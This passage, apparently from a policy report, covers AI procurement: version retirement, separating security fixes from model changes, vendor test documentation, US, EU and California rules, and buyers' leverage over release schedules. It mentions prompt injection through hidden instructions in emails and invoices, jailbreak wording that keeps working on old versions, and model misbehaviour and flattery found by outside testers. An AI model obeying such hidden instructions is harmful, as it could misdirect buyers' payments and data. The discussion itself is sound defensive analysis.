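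GPT-5.3-Codex also became Copilot's base model, the one companies get if they have not approved any other. According to GitHub's *Base and long-term support (LTS) models*, a new base model is switched on for all business customers within 60 days of being named, so a company whose review took longer would have received the model before the review was finished. The change was complete on 17 May, according to GitHub's *GPT-5.3-Codex is now the base model for Copilot Business and Enterprise* (2026), with less than nine months of the promised year remaining.

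GitHub's guarantee is also short compared with what customers get elsewhere. OpenAI plans to keep GPT-5.3-Codex on its own API until 1 April 2027, eight weeks after GitHub's guarantee ends, and Microsoft's ordinary term on Azure is six months longer than GitHub's. But GitHub made its commitment from the start, while OpenAI's customers learned their date only in October 2026.

Old models take up computing capacity, so in September 2026 Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to customers who already used them, and some vendors charge for extended access. A personal blog, *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*, lists extended access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Bedrock at $6 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, twice the original price. That could be a bargain for a company with little traffic and an expensive approval process, but a heavy user would do better to pay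 for the migration.

An open-weight model offers the most certainty, since buyers who have downloaded it can run the same version for as long as they like. But they have to supply the computers and maintain the safeguards around the model themselves.

Contracts for a stable version would also reduce what vendors gain from releasing models quickly. A customer committed to one model for a year loses little if the next one arrives two weeks late, but much more if the version it chose turns out to have faults, so it has reason to prefer a vendor that tests for longer. In the testing model described earlier, such contracts justify more testing because they reduce the loss from a day's delay and increase the loss from remaining faults.

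Retiring a version can also leave buyers unable to rerun the model behind a past decision, and they may discover this too late. A bank that has to explain why its model rejected a loan two years ago, for example, may no longer have access to that model. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to retired models for comparative studies. It has committed to preserving the weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves) and hopes to make past models available again, but it has given no date. A buyer with long-term legal duties should save its own record of each request, answer and model version.

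### Known flaws in old versions

The main objection to long-lived versions is that they keep their known flaws. If someone discovers wording that gets around a model's restrictions, it will keep working against every customer who stays on that version for stability, unless the vendor blocks it by other means. Attackers also have longer to study an old model and share what they find.

Newer models often behave better. OpenAI's monitor flagged GPT-6 Astra less than half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, an improvement that a customer who stayed on Sol would have missed. But an update can also make a model worse, as happened when one made GPT-4o too flattering. People have also had less time to discover a new model's faults.

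The security risk of keeping an older model version depends on who can send it text. An agent that sorts a company's own records receives little text from strangers, so an attacker has few ways to influence it. An agent that reads emails from the public and can also send money is exposed every day, because any email might contain hidden instructions. A buyer could reasonably keep the first agent's model for 18 months and test the second's every quarter against attacks made public since the last review.

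Buyers should also plan for a vendor withdrawing a version on security grounds. Microsoft reserves the right to retire a model early if it has security or compliance problems, much like OpenAI's safety exception. A buyer can't sensibly ask a vendor to give up this right, but it can ask for a written reason for any withdrawal and keep a backup model that has already passed its tests.

### Separating security fixes from changes in behaviour

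A good contract would let the vendor fix security problems quickly without replacing the model the buyer approved. This is easiest when the problem is in the ordinary software on the servers that run the model. Microsoft promises that the weights of a generally available model stay fixed and that its security patches to this software don't affect the model's outputs. The buyer can accept such patches without notice.

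Vendors can also change the filters that check requests and answers. A new filter can protect old and new versions of a model on the same day, which partly answers the objection to keeping old ones. But a stricter filter may block legitimate requests, such as a hospital's questions about poisons. The contract could let the vendor apply a new filter immediately if it promptly tells the buyer what changed. The buyer would then rerun its private test and could leave without penalty if the results fell below the agreed minimum.

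Changes to a model's weights are much harder to isolate. In conventional software, an engineer can often fix a flaw by editing a few lines without changing the rest. In a language model, the same weights that make it refuse a malicious instruction also make it follow a legitimate one, so training that changes one behavior can change the other.

Suppose a vendor trains a model to ignore instructions hidden in documents, so that hidden text in an invoice can't cause it to pay a criminal's account. The new version might also start ignoring a supplier's genuine note that prices are in euros from May. The model would then process the buyer's invoices incorrectly, though the vendor meant only to improve security. The vendor and the buyer would have to look for the problem by testing, because nobody could find it by reading the weights.

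The contract should therefore treat any change to the weights as a new version with a new name. It should also require the vendor to keep the old version available long enough for the buyer to complete its checks, except in an emergency. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 similarly bars vendors from making material changes, without the government's approval, to a system the military relies on. It is hard to judge whether a change to a model is material, but a buyer can define this by results. For example, the buyer might require the new version to meet the same minimum scores on the buyer's private test and complete 300 tasks without a serious failure.

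Such a test would still miss some rare faults. If an update caused a serious failure once in 200 tasks, a 300-task test would have a 22% chance of missing it. A buyer can reduce this risk by sending copies of its live requests to the new version for a few weeks while the old one keeps doing the work. Staff can then look into the cases where the two versions' answers differ. The new version can't harm anyone during this period as long as it can't act on what it reads.

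## Making documented testing a condition of purchase

A buyer's own tests can show whether a model processes invoices correctly, but not whether the developer checked it for dangerous abilities or how hard outsiders tried to get around its safeguards. The buyer needs records from the developer and its testers to find that out, and it has the best chance of getting them before it signs, while the vendor still wants the contract. US civilian agencies already have to request some of these documents, and laws in California and the European Union require large developers to produce several of them. How useful the documents are depends on how precisely the buyer words its request and whether anyone checks the answers.

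### What to ask for

A buyer who receives the system card before awarding the contract can see which tests the developer chose to report and which risks it found, and can still choose another vendor. A vendor could satisfy a loosely worded request with a card for a related model, or with one that leaves out the tests that went badly. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, for example, did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro. The buyer should ask for a card that names the model on offer, lists every kind of test the developer ran, and records any later corrections.

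The contract should specify the model's exact version, reasoning setting, standing instructions and safety filters, and the vendor should report test results for that configuration. Otherwise, a vendor could name the right version but report scores from its most expensive reasoning setting while basing its price on a cheaper one. If a reseller adds its own filters or instructions, the developer's results no longer fully apply to what the customer is buying, so the reseller should test the combination.

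A third-party report shows that somebody outside the company examined the model. How much this proves depends on the access window and on what the testers could see. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access that a buyer could cite in a contract:

| Level | What testers can do | What they learn about the model |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send requests and read the answers | Minimal information |
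| AL2 | Also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words | Substantial information |
| AL3 | Examine all of its internal workings and train it further | Comprehensive information |

A vendor could give a friendly tester three days at the lowest level and advertise the model as independently tested. The buyer should ask for the dates, the level, who paid, whether the developer could edit the report, and what the testers could not establish. The last answer may be the most useful, because a purchasing officer who checked only that an outside report on GPT-6 Astra existed would have missed Apollo Research's warning that its results were inconclusive.

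A list of known failures helps the buyer decide where to use the model and where to keep a person in charge. It also gives the buyer grounds for complaint if the vendor knew of a serious fault and left it out. A useful entry gives a rate and the conditions, such as "misreads about 2% of handwritten totals", rather than a general warning that AI can make mistakes. The list proves little about failures the vendor did not look for.

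An incident-notice clause commits the vendor to report future incidents, which limits how long a customer keeps using a model after the vendor has learned of a problem. It is not evidence of earlier testing. A vendor can weaken the commitment by defining "incident" narrowly or by counting the days from the end of its own investigation. The buyer should require the notice period to start when the vendor first detects the problem, and should accept an incomplete first report.

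Retesting after material changes shows whether the old results still apply, but it is hard to decide which changes count as material. In September 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for US federal agencies, issued a contract clause that addresses this. According to Will's (2026) *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, contractors have seven calendar days to report a material change that substantially increases bias, weakens safeguards, or makes a model less capable or truthful.

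A vendor that doesn't test an update may never learn that it made the model worse, so it would have nothing to report. A seven-day reporting deadline can also be too long. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update after three days, so a contractor could have reported a similar change on time but after it was gone. Buyers would be better protected if they required notice and new test results before any change to the model, whether or not the vendor expects a difference.

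### A minimum condition or a scored factor

Suppose a buyer gives each vendor two scores out of 100, one for capability on the buyer's private test and one for evidence of testing. Vendor A scores 95 for capability but 40 for evidence, because it supplied a card for an earlier version and no outside report. Vendor B scores 90 for capability and 85 for evidence.

A minimum condition excludes any vendor that scores below a set mark. A minimum of 60 excludes A, however capable its model is, while a minimum of 40 lets A qualify and win on capability. Either way, B gains nothing by scoring 85 instead of 60, so vendors have reason to stop at the minimum. A high minimum can also leave the buyer with one eligible vendor, which could then raise its price.

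When testing is a scored factor, the buyer adds the two marks using fixed weights. If w is the weight on testing, A's total is 95 − 55w and B's is 90 − 5w. B wins when w is more than 10%.

| Weight on testing | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95 | 90 |
| 10% | 89.5 | 89.5 |
| 20% | 84 | 89 |
| 30% | 78.5 | 88.5 |

If a buyer scores two products only on capability and testing, they tie when the weight on testing equals the capability gap divided by the sum of the capability and testing gaps. Here, that is 5 / (5 + 45), or 10 percent. The weight can therefore be small when the leading models are nearly equal in capability, as they often are.

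A scored factor also rewards improvement above the minimum. At a weight of 20%, A could not match B by improving its model alone, since even a perfect capability mark would bring its total only to 88. It would have to raise its testing mark from 40 to 65.

Price makes this harder. If price counts for 30%, and A scores 100 on it while B scores 80, testing must count for more than 19% for B to win, so a buyer that added a token 10% for testing would still choose A.

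The buyer's scoring method also affects which bid wins. Some buyers rescale each criterion so that the best bid gets 100 and the worst gets zero. If A and B were the only bidders and capability and testing the only criteria, A would score 100 and 0, B would score 0 and 100, and B would win only if testing counted for more than half. A five-point gap in capability and a 45-point gap in testing would both become 100-point gaps. Buyers should try their formula on made-up bids before they publish it.

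Minimum requirements work best for things a vendor either has or lacks, such as a model card for the version being bought, while scoring is better for differences of degree, such as the depth of outside testing. A buyer can use both by excluding vendors that supply no test results for the product on sale and ranking the rest partly on the strength of their evidence.

### Waiting after release

A buyer could also refuse to choose a model until some time after its release. Suppose developer A releases a model on 1 March, and developer B releases one on 15 March after two more weeks of testing. A buyer that orders the newest model at once chooses A's. If the buyer instead waits until 31 March and compares everything on sale, it can choose B's, so A gains no advantage with that buyer by releasing two weeks earlier.

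The rule needs careful wording. If the buyer instead requires every model to have been on sale for 30 days, A becomes eligible on 31 March and B on 14 April, so A still has a two-week advantage, but it starts later.

The buyer could fix this by starting the 30 days only when a model is on sale and its outside test report is complete. If A's testers finish on 29 March, A becomes eligible on 28 April, two weeks after B. A vendor then gains nothing with this buyer by releasing a model before the testing is done.

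The effect on a developer's schedule depends on how many customers wait. In the earlier testing model, a developer lost $5 million for each day of delay, and the best testing time was 42 days. If customers responsible for two fifths of that loss began comparing all models at the end of a 30-day window, the loss would fall to $3 million a day, at least for delays that fit within the window, and the best testing time would rise to 72 days.

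A buyer that waits forgoes the new model's benefits during the delay. Suppose an agency handles 100,000 claims a month and a new model would save 50 cents on each. A 30-day wait would cost the agency $50,000. If adopting the model immediately could expose the agency to a fault costing $2 million, waiting saves money on average when there is more than a 2.5% chance that such a fault exists and is discovered during the 30 days.

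Some faults do appear that quickly, as GPT-4o's flattery did. But it was five weeks after the release of Claude Opus 4.6 that METR reported the misbehaviour Anthropic's assessment had missed, which would have been too late for this agency. A waiting buyer also relies on other people to use the model first. If every customer waited, fewer faults would be found through use, and outside testers would have to find more of them.

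A 30-day wait may add no delay for a buyer that already spends six weeks checking a new model, because the wait and the checks can overlap. The Pentagon has taken the opposite approach and aims to deploy new models within 30 days.

### What civilian buying rules ask for

US civilian agencies follow guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) when buying AI. OMB's memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), directs agencies to test the systems vendors offer them "to the greatest extent practicable". Under the memorandum, contracts must also let the agency evaluate the system regularly after buying it.

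A federal agency must use its own data for independent evaluations, and, as in a private test, the vendor should not be able to see that data. The vendor must provide enough access and time for the evaluations, and the contract must describe the vendor's own test procedures. The agency may let the vendor do the testing instead, but it must oversee the work closely and, if practicable, get enough detail to verify or reproduce the results.

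M-25-22 is weaker on updates. It encourages but does not require agencies to make vendors meet performance standards before deploying a new version, or return to the old version if the new one falls short. It also does not cover national security systems or common commercial products with embedded AI, such as a word processor that suggests text.

Vought asks agencies to look for "state-of-the-art AI capabilities" when they research the market, but sets no deadline for adopting them. An agency could follow this advice and still buy an older model that did better in its tests.

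Vought's second memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04, 2025), implements President Trump's order that language models bought by the government should be truthful and politically neutral. It directly requires agencies to request an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way to report bad outputs, and a model, system or data card. It lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

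The card is meant for checking political bias, but it has wider uses. Vought notes that cards often include known risks, the steps taken to reduce them, and benchmark scores. He adds in a footnote that an agency may use the documents more broadly in judging offers if its tender includes suitable criteria. An agency could therefore give documented testing a 20% weight without waiting for a new rule.

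Under M-26-04, agencies can ask for more detail, including the methods and results of bias tests and any filters or instructions that a reseller has added. These requests should concern truthfulness or neutrality. The memorandum does not call for evidence about hacking or biological weapons, two of the dangers that outside testers examine most closely. It also specifies no access window and includes no preference for new models.

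The GSA clause took effect on 19 October 2026. In *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the law firm Wiley reported that GSA planned to add it in November to the standing contracts through which agencies buy many ordinary products. The clause doesn't reward newness, and unlike M-25-22, it expressly covers document and productivity tools that use AI.

The clause's strongest provision on testing lets the government run automated assessments of a model's bias, truthfulness, safety and other qualities. The government can suspend use of the model at any time. Will notes that the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor had dealt with the performance problem. Contractors have 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause, compared with seven days for harmful changes, but a serious failure that breaks no term of the clause might not trigger the shorter deadline.

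Public buyers in Europe can use the EU's voluntary model contractual clauses for AI, which a group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission updated in 2025. The full version is for high-risk systems, such as software that helps decide who receives a public benefit, and a lighter version covers other systems. Under the full version, the supplier has to provide technical documentation, test the system, and meet levels of accuracy and robustness agreed in the contract. The supplier does not have to use the newest model. Because the clauses concern the whole system, a buyer would need to add its own terms to learn how a developer had tested the underlying frontier model.

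British guidance is less specific. The government's Guidelines for AI Procurement, published in 2020, advise departments to consider a system's technical limitations when comparing bids and to plan for its whole life, including continued testing. They warn against systems whose workings nobody can explain. A separate procurement policy note on AI, PPN 017, mainly helps departments find out whether bidders have used AI to write their tenders or will use it to deliver a service. Neither document favours new models or makes a pre-release test report a general condition of purchase.

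### Documents that developers already have to produce

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. In the report, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. They must also publish a framework explaining how they manage such risks. A system card that contains the required information can serve as the transparency report.

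A buyer can make these documents a condition of purchase with almost no extra work for the vendor, which has to write them anyway. But SB 53 sets no minimum amount of testing, and it concerns catastrophes rather than everyday errors. It applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a capable model trained with less falls outside the law. Developers can also remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security from the documents, though they have to describe what kind of information they removed and why.

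Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, generally within 15 days. The law doesn't require them to tell their customers at the same time. A buyer could ask for the relevant parts of each report on the day the state receives it, or sooner if the incident affects the model the buyer uses.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give some of it to companies that build products on their models. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary code of practice. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to write a safety framework and, for each of their most capable models, a Model Report for the EU's AI Office. That report covers the developer's risk assessment and safeguards and includes any available reports from outside evaluators.

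The full Model Report isn't automatically public, and customers have no general right to it. But a buyer could ask for a redacted copy under a confidentiality agreement, and the vendor couldn't object that the report would be too expensive to write, since it already exists.

The code also calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access without explaining what this means in practice, as Charnock and colleagues point out. They suggest that their three access levels correspond to the code's three standards: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. If they are right, a developer could cite best practice after letting testers do no more than send requests and read answers. A buyer that wants AL2 testing should therefore write that into its tender instead of asking for compliance with the code.

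### Whether paperwork would replace testing

Vendors may respond to these requirements by improving their documents instead of their tests. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticised M-26-04 for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for subjecting existing contracts to little scrutiny. Agencies have to request a card, but the memorandum gives no standard for judging the quality of the tests the card describes. In the example above, vendor B's 85 might reflect better writing rather than better testing.

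Vendors can optimise a document for buyers much as they optimise a benchmark score, and writing it may occupy employees who would otherwise run the tests. A buyer can reduce the incentive to do this by repeating a small part of the vendor's testing. Suppose a card reports a 95% success rate on a kind of task, and the buyer runs 100 similar tasks and gets 85 successes. If the card were right, a result that poor would occur less than once in 1,000 times. The buyer should then ask the vendor to explain the difference before trusting the rest of the card.

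M-25-22 calls for vendor tests that the agency can reproduce. Agencies can't check every result this way, since a benefits agency shouldn't be trying to reproduce tests of biological weapons knowledge. For those tests, the buyer has to depend on outside specialists and on the penalties for lying. Vought tells agencies to identify the relevant requirements as material to payment, which supports ending the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation.

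Even honest documentation is of little use to a buyer who can't interpret it. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, found that America's military services have no shared standard for how much evidence is enough. Each decides which statistical methods to accept, how large a sample it needs and which attacks to simulate. If the Air Force approved an AI system that predicts faults in aircraft engines, the Navy would still start a new evaluation before using it on ships' turbines, and would not have to look at the Air Force's evidence. Some differences in testing are sensible because ships and aircraft differ. But a common format for model and data cards would let the Navy see which tests it still needed to run.

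A common format would save civilian buyers time too. If 100 agencies each spend a week reading the same system card, they use about two years of staff time and may reach different conclusions. One specialist team could review the developer's general tests for all of them, so each agency would only need to test the model on the agency's own tasks.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes something similar for the Pentagon. Vendors would have to take part in benchmarking before winning a contract, and the department's own specialists would try to make the models fail. The results would go into a central collection, and workshops would teach procurement officers how to use them. The proposal would add $10 million to an existing $10 million budget for testing and research. That is small for the Pentagon, but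 few cities or hospitals could pay for anything comparable by themselves.

A purchasing rule can also miss free models. Vought does not require agencies to apply M-26-04 to models they get under a free, open-source licence, although they should still set up their own checks before using one. A city could partly close a similar gap by requiring a short document check before staff connect any AI tool to city data, however they obtained the tool.

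### Small vendors and secrets

Documentation can favour large vendors because much of its cost is fixed. If a set of tests and reports costs $500,000, a developer with 1,000 business customers can recover it by charging each of them $500, while a start-up with 20 would need to charge each $25,000. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, asked GSA to phase in its clause and reduce compliance burdens that it said could fall disproportionately on some companies. PSC's members have an interest in lighter rules, but this example supports the general concern.

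Buyers can reduce the burden by accepting documents that vendors have already prepared for regulators. A small company that builds a product on Claude could give buyers Anthropic's system card and test only its own additions. Buyers can also ask for less evidence when the stakes are low. A tool that suggests headlines for a council newsletter needs less than one that decides who gets housing.

Lighter rules for suppliers can also leave gaps. GSA's final clause requires contractors to pass its terms on only to subcontractors that handle government data. The chip company Nvidia had argued during the consultation that obligations should depend on who handles the data, not who made the model. This limit protects a developer that publishes a model and has no further part in the contract. But the agency may then have to rely on a contractor that didn't train the model and can't say how its developer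 tested it. Vought acknowledges the same difficulty with resellers, whose disclosures depend on the developer's cooperation. An agency could respond by scoring a bid lower when evidence is missing, or by doing more of the testing itself.

Vendors can have both good and bad reasons to keep test details secret. A detailed account of how testers got round a model's safeguards could help criminals do the same. Vought advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, demanding sensitive technical data such as a model's weights. GSA's June draft went further by exempting trade secrets from its documentation requirements, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Vendors could use such an exemption to withhold embarrassing results, because they can call almost any internal test a trade secret.

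Most buyers don't need the secrets. A bank needs to know that testers made 2,000 attempts to extract customer data and succeeded in six, and whether the vendor has fixed the weakness, but not how the six successful requests were worded. Charnock and colleagues describe safeguards that other industries use when outsiders have to see more, including confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts, logs of every file opened, and rooms where reviewers can read documents but not copy them. An outside evaluator could read the full test records under these conditions and confirm in writing that the vendor's summary is accurate and leaves out no serious failure.

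## Whether buyers have enough leverage to change release schedules

Business customers have already helped push AI prices down, and they could probably obtain better test records. Delaying a release is harder, because a company that waits alone gains little and developers also earn money from consumers. A few very large customers, cloud providers or governments could have more effect. In earlier campaigns for safer products, suppliers changed faster when they stood to lose money than when buyers only asked.

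### Why each buyer prefers not to wait

Suppose 100 companies of equal size buy frontier models. A company that waits 30 days for a new model gives up $50,000 in savings. But its decision makes early release slightly less profitable, so developers test a little longer, and each company avoids $2,000 in losses from faults. The wait therefore prevents $200,000 in losses across the group, but the company that waited gave up $50,000 to avoid only $2,000 of its own.

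This table shows how one company fares compared with a market in which nobody waits. The amounts are illustrative.

| The company's choice | No other company waits | The other 99 wait |
|---|---|---|
| Buy at once | $0 | $198,000 |
| Wait | −$48,000 | $150,000 |
| Wait and avoid a further $60,000 in its own losses | $12,000 | $210,000 |

In the first two rows, buying immediately leaves a company $48,000 better off than waiting, whatever the others do. If every company reasons this way, none will wait, even though each would be $150,000 better off if they all did.

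The last row adds a private benefit, such as a 3% chance of avoiding a fault that would cost the company $2 million. Waiting is then the better choice whatever other companies do, as it is with any private benefit above $48,000. But if too many companies wait, fewer faults come to light through use. The private benefit then shrinks, and some companies might go back to buying at once.

Paying for tests creates a similar problem. A company that tests a model on its own invoices keeps most of the benefit, but if it pays specialists to find out whether the model could help someone attack a hospital, most of the benefit goes to hospitals and patients. Buyers are therefore more likely to insist on reliability than on tests for dangerous abilities. Even if all 100 companies reached an agreement, they could still ignore harm to outsiders.

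Large buyers have more reason to wait. If 25 of the companies waited together, each would gain $50,000 (25 × $2,000), which equals its cost of waiting. A single customer as large as those 25 combined would also break even, without needing anyone else's agreement.

### How concentrated the spending is

Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reported in Fortune that the top 1% of spenders in Ramp's data account for about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's enterprise revenue. Ramp's letter gives no percentage, only the phrase "the vast majority". Ramp can see its customers' spending but not the developers' accounts, so the 80% figure is a rough estimate.

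Anthropic's revenue is also heavily concentrated. Sacra's *Anthropic*, which summarises the company's share-sale prospectus, reports that about 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the year to September 2026. Together they provided 74% of revenue. The five largest customers provided about 25% in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $8.3 billion, though none provided more than 10%.

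Five customers could coordinate far more easily than 11,900. In the earlier testing model, a delay costs the developer $5 million a day. If these five customers accounted for a quarter of that cost and stopped rewarding early release, it would fall to $3.75 million a day and the best testing time would rise from 42 days to 59. But the largest spenders may not be the customers who care most about being first.

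Anthropic did not name the two customers that each provided 12% of its 2025 revenue. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026) reports that some investors guessed they were the coding companies Cursor and GitHub Copilot. If the guess is right, these customers are unlikely to wait before adopting a new model. They sell AI to programmers, who adopt new models quickly, and a coding tool that lacked the latest Claude for a month could lose subscribers to one that had it.

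Large customers can at least leave easily. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, explains that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and that many contracts let them cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic owes much of its computing bill whether or not customers use its models. By November its purchase and lease commitments had reached about $895 billion, with $69.8 billion due within a year.

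These commitments make Anthropic more vulnerable to customers' threats to leave, but they also increase the pressure to release models that bring in revenue. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with minimum spending, and those customers give up much of their ability to leave. Most of the market is still free to bargain. In September, contracted future revenue was $13.8 billion, less than Anthropic earned in the previous three months.

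Customers' resistance to high prices has coincided with large price cuts. In June 2026, companies were complaining about their AI bills, and Sam Altman called this "the most fair criticism of AI so far", according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). By September, the average price that Ramp's customers paid per million tokens had fallen 41%, from its March peak of $1.15 to 68 cents. Some customers had switched to cheaper models, but developers had also cut prices. OpenAI reduced the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, and Anthropic estimated that its own cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

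Buyers can enforce a demand for lower prices more easily than a demand for more testing. Every customer can see prices, compare them between vendors in seconds, and benefit immediately when they fall. A customer who switches to a better-tested model has to take much of the improvement on trust.

### Companies that choose on behalf of others

Cloud providers could require outside testing without getting thousands of customers to agree. If Amazon refused to list an Anthropic model on Bedrock until an outside test report was complete, the rule would apply to every Bedrock customer. But customers in a hurry could buy the model from Anthropic or another cloud provider, so Amazon would lose sales unless its competitors adopted the same rule.

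Amazon also profits from Anthropic's growth. It sells Claude, and Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over ten years. Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $74 billion on paper in April, according to Fortune (2026). Google also invests in Anthropic, supplies it and sells Claude. Both companies would lose more from a disastrous model than an ordinary reseller would, but they would also gain more from fast sales.

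Software companies have influence through their defaults. Most users of an office assistant never change its model, so a vendor could delay adoption of a new model by keeping a tested version as the default for another month, without asking any users to wait. The vendor could still offer the new model to customers who wanted it, so the delay would cost it less than refusing to sell the model.

Some software companies can also threaten to leave a frontier developer. Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Sacra, citing a Forbes report, says the legal software company Spellbook moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic began competing with it in contract review. Spellbook moved for commercial reasons, but a company that can do so could also switch because of poor testing.

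Governments can set one rule for many agencies, and they can require evidence about public dangers that a private buyer has little reason to pay for. But the law limits how they can use their buying power. A judge ruled against the Pentagon over its blacklisting of Anthropic, calling it illegal retaliation for the company's criticism of the administration, The Information reported. A government that wants longer testing therefore has a stronger legal position if it applies a published criterion to every bidder than if it punishes one company.

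Insurers could charge less to cover well-tested models, as they do for buildings with sprinklers. But an insurer pays only up to the limit of its policy. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $5 billion in harm and the developer's policy covers $500 million. Testing that halves the chance prevents $25 million of expected harm but saves the insurer only $2.5 million in expected claims, so the insurer would offer at most a small discount. Anthropic, for example, warns in its prospectus that catastrophic liabilities could exceed its coverage. No insurer is publicly known to have delayed a frontier model.

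### Revenue and uses that buyers cannot control

Business buyers have less influence over OpenAI than over Anthropic. InterCapital, an investment firm, says about 85% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, while most of OpenAI's comes from consumers. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by August 2026. Even if every large company were willing to wait an extra month for OpenAI's next model, OpenAI could still release it on schedule to keep those users from moving to Gemini.

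Vendors also find it easier to refuse a customer's terms when demand exceeds supply. Anthropic imposed usage limits that frustrated many customers, according to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company spent $5 billion on short-term computing capacity in the third quarter. Buying so much expensive capacity suggests that Anthropic was short of it.

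A shortage can also reduce the reward for early release. A developer that is already selling all its capacity can't serve many new customers on launch day, so it loses less revenue from a two-week delay. Anthropic cut its prices in the same quarter, which suggests it still had to compete for customers despite the shortage.

Buyers have the least influence over models that developers use themselves. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development, four times the $2.4 billion it spent on serving customers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's main business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. On that reading, a new model can be valuable to its developer before anyone buys it.

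Customers who wait for a public release do not slow this internal use, and they could widen the gap between the models a developer uses and the ones outsiders can examine. A contract could partly address that gap by requiring the developer to report on tests of its internal models, though few customers have an obvious business reason to ask for this.

### What happened when large buyers made demands

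In April 2025 Patrick Opet, chief information security officer of JPMorgan Chase, made a public complaint that closely matches the one about AI releases. In *An open letter to third-party suppliers*, Opet (2025) wrote that competition had led software companies to rush out products without adequate security. He asked suppliers to give security at least as much priority as new products and to show continuous evidence that their protections worked. He also urged other buyers to reject insecure ways of connecting outside software to their systems.

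In his letter, Opet set no deadline and did not say which suppliers JPMorgan would drop. *Third-Party Risk Alarm* (Shashoua, 2025) reports that the letter caused a stir at a major security conference and beyond. Nobody appears to have published data on whether suppliers then delayed releases or made their products safer. Some may have made changes for JPMorgan privately.

The US government had already tried to organise similar demands. The *Secure by Demand Guide* (2024), published by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI, lists questions for software buyers to ask before, during and after a purchase, such as whether the manufacturer has eliminated default passwords. The agencies observed that buyers often check how well a vendor protects its own offices and servers but not how it makes its products secure. An AI buyer makes the same mistake if it asks where a vendor stores data but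 not how it tested the model. Vendors don't have to answer the questions, and no one has published an estimate of the guide's effect on them.

The Leapfrog Group provides better evidence because researchers measured what happened. Large American employers that pay for their workers' health care founded the group in 2000 to make hospitals safer. They asked hospitals to have doctors order drugs by computer, staff intensive care units with specialists, and send patients who needed certain risky operations to hospitals experienced in them. Managed Care's *Leapfrog Group Actions Will Be Felt Throughout the Health Care System* describes the planned rewards, including more patients, better prices and public recognition.

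Hospitals changed slowly in the regions that Leapfrog targeted first, which Moran and Scanlon (2013) studied in *Slow progress on meeting hospital safety standards*. According to *Study* in Becker's Hospital Review, the share that fully met the standard for computerised drug orders rose from 2.9% to 8.1% between 2002 and 2007, and the share that met the staffing standard rose from 14.7% to 31.4%. Only 60% of the hospitals reported data at the start, and that share hardly changed.

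Leapfrog may not have caused even these gains. An earlier study by the Center for Studying Health System Change compared five communities that Leapfrog had targeted with seven that it had not. *Leapfrog standards are hard for hospitals to meet* reports that hospitals in the targeted communities had not made significantly more progress by 2003. That was early in the campaign, but a later comparison also suggests a small effect. According to PSQH's *The Leapfrog Group's CPOE Standard and Evaluation Tool*, 10.7% of surveyed hospitals in Leapfrog's regions met the drug-ordering standard in 2008, compared with about 8% in a 2007 survey of community hospitals.

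Hospital executives said Leapfrog had raised awareness of safety, but many said local employers and insurers gave them little financial reason to meet the standards. Moran and Scanlon likewise suggest that hospitals saw no threat to their market share. The employers had agreed on what to ask for, but too few sent their employees elsewhere when a hospital refused. The standards were also expensive to meet, and some doctors resented them.

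Visa had much more control over its merchants. The card companies' security standard, PCI DSS, sets rules for how merchants protect customers' card details. Visa reported that the share of the largest US merchants with validated compliance rose from about 12% in March 2006 to 77% at the end of 2007, and credited the increase to financial incentives, education and fines.

The fines fell on the banks that process merchants' card payments. Digital Transactions put them at $5,000 to $25,000 a month for each large merchant that missed the 2007 deadline. Merchants could also lose Visa's best rates, which eWeek said were worth as much as $10 million to $20 million a year to the largest of them. The maximum fine was $300,000 a year per merchant, so losing those rates was potentially a far stronger threat.

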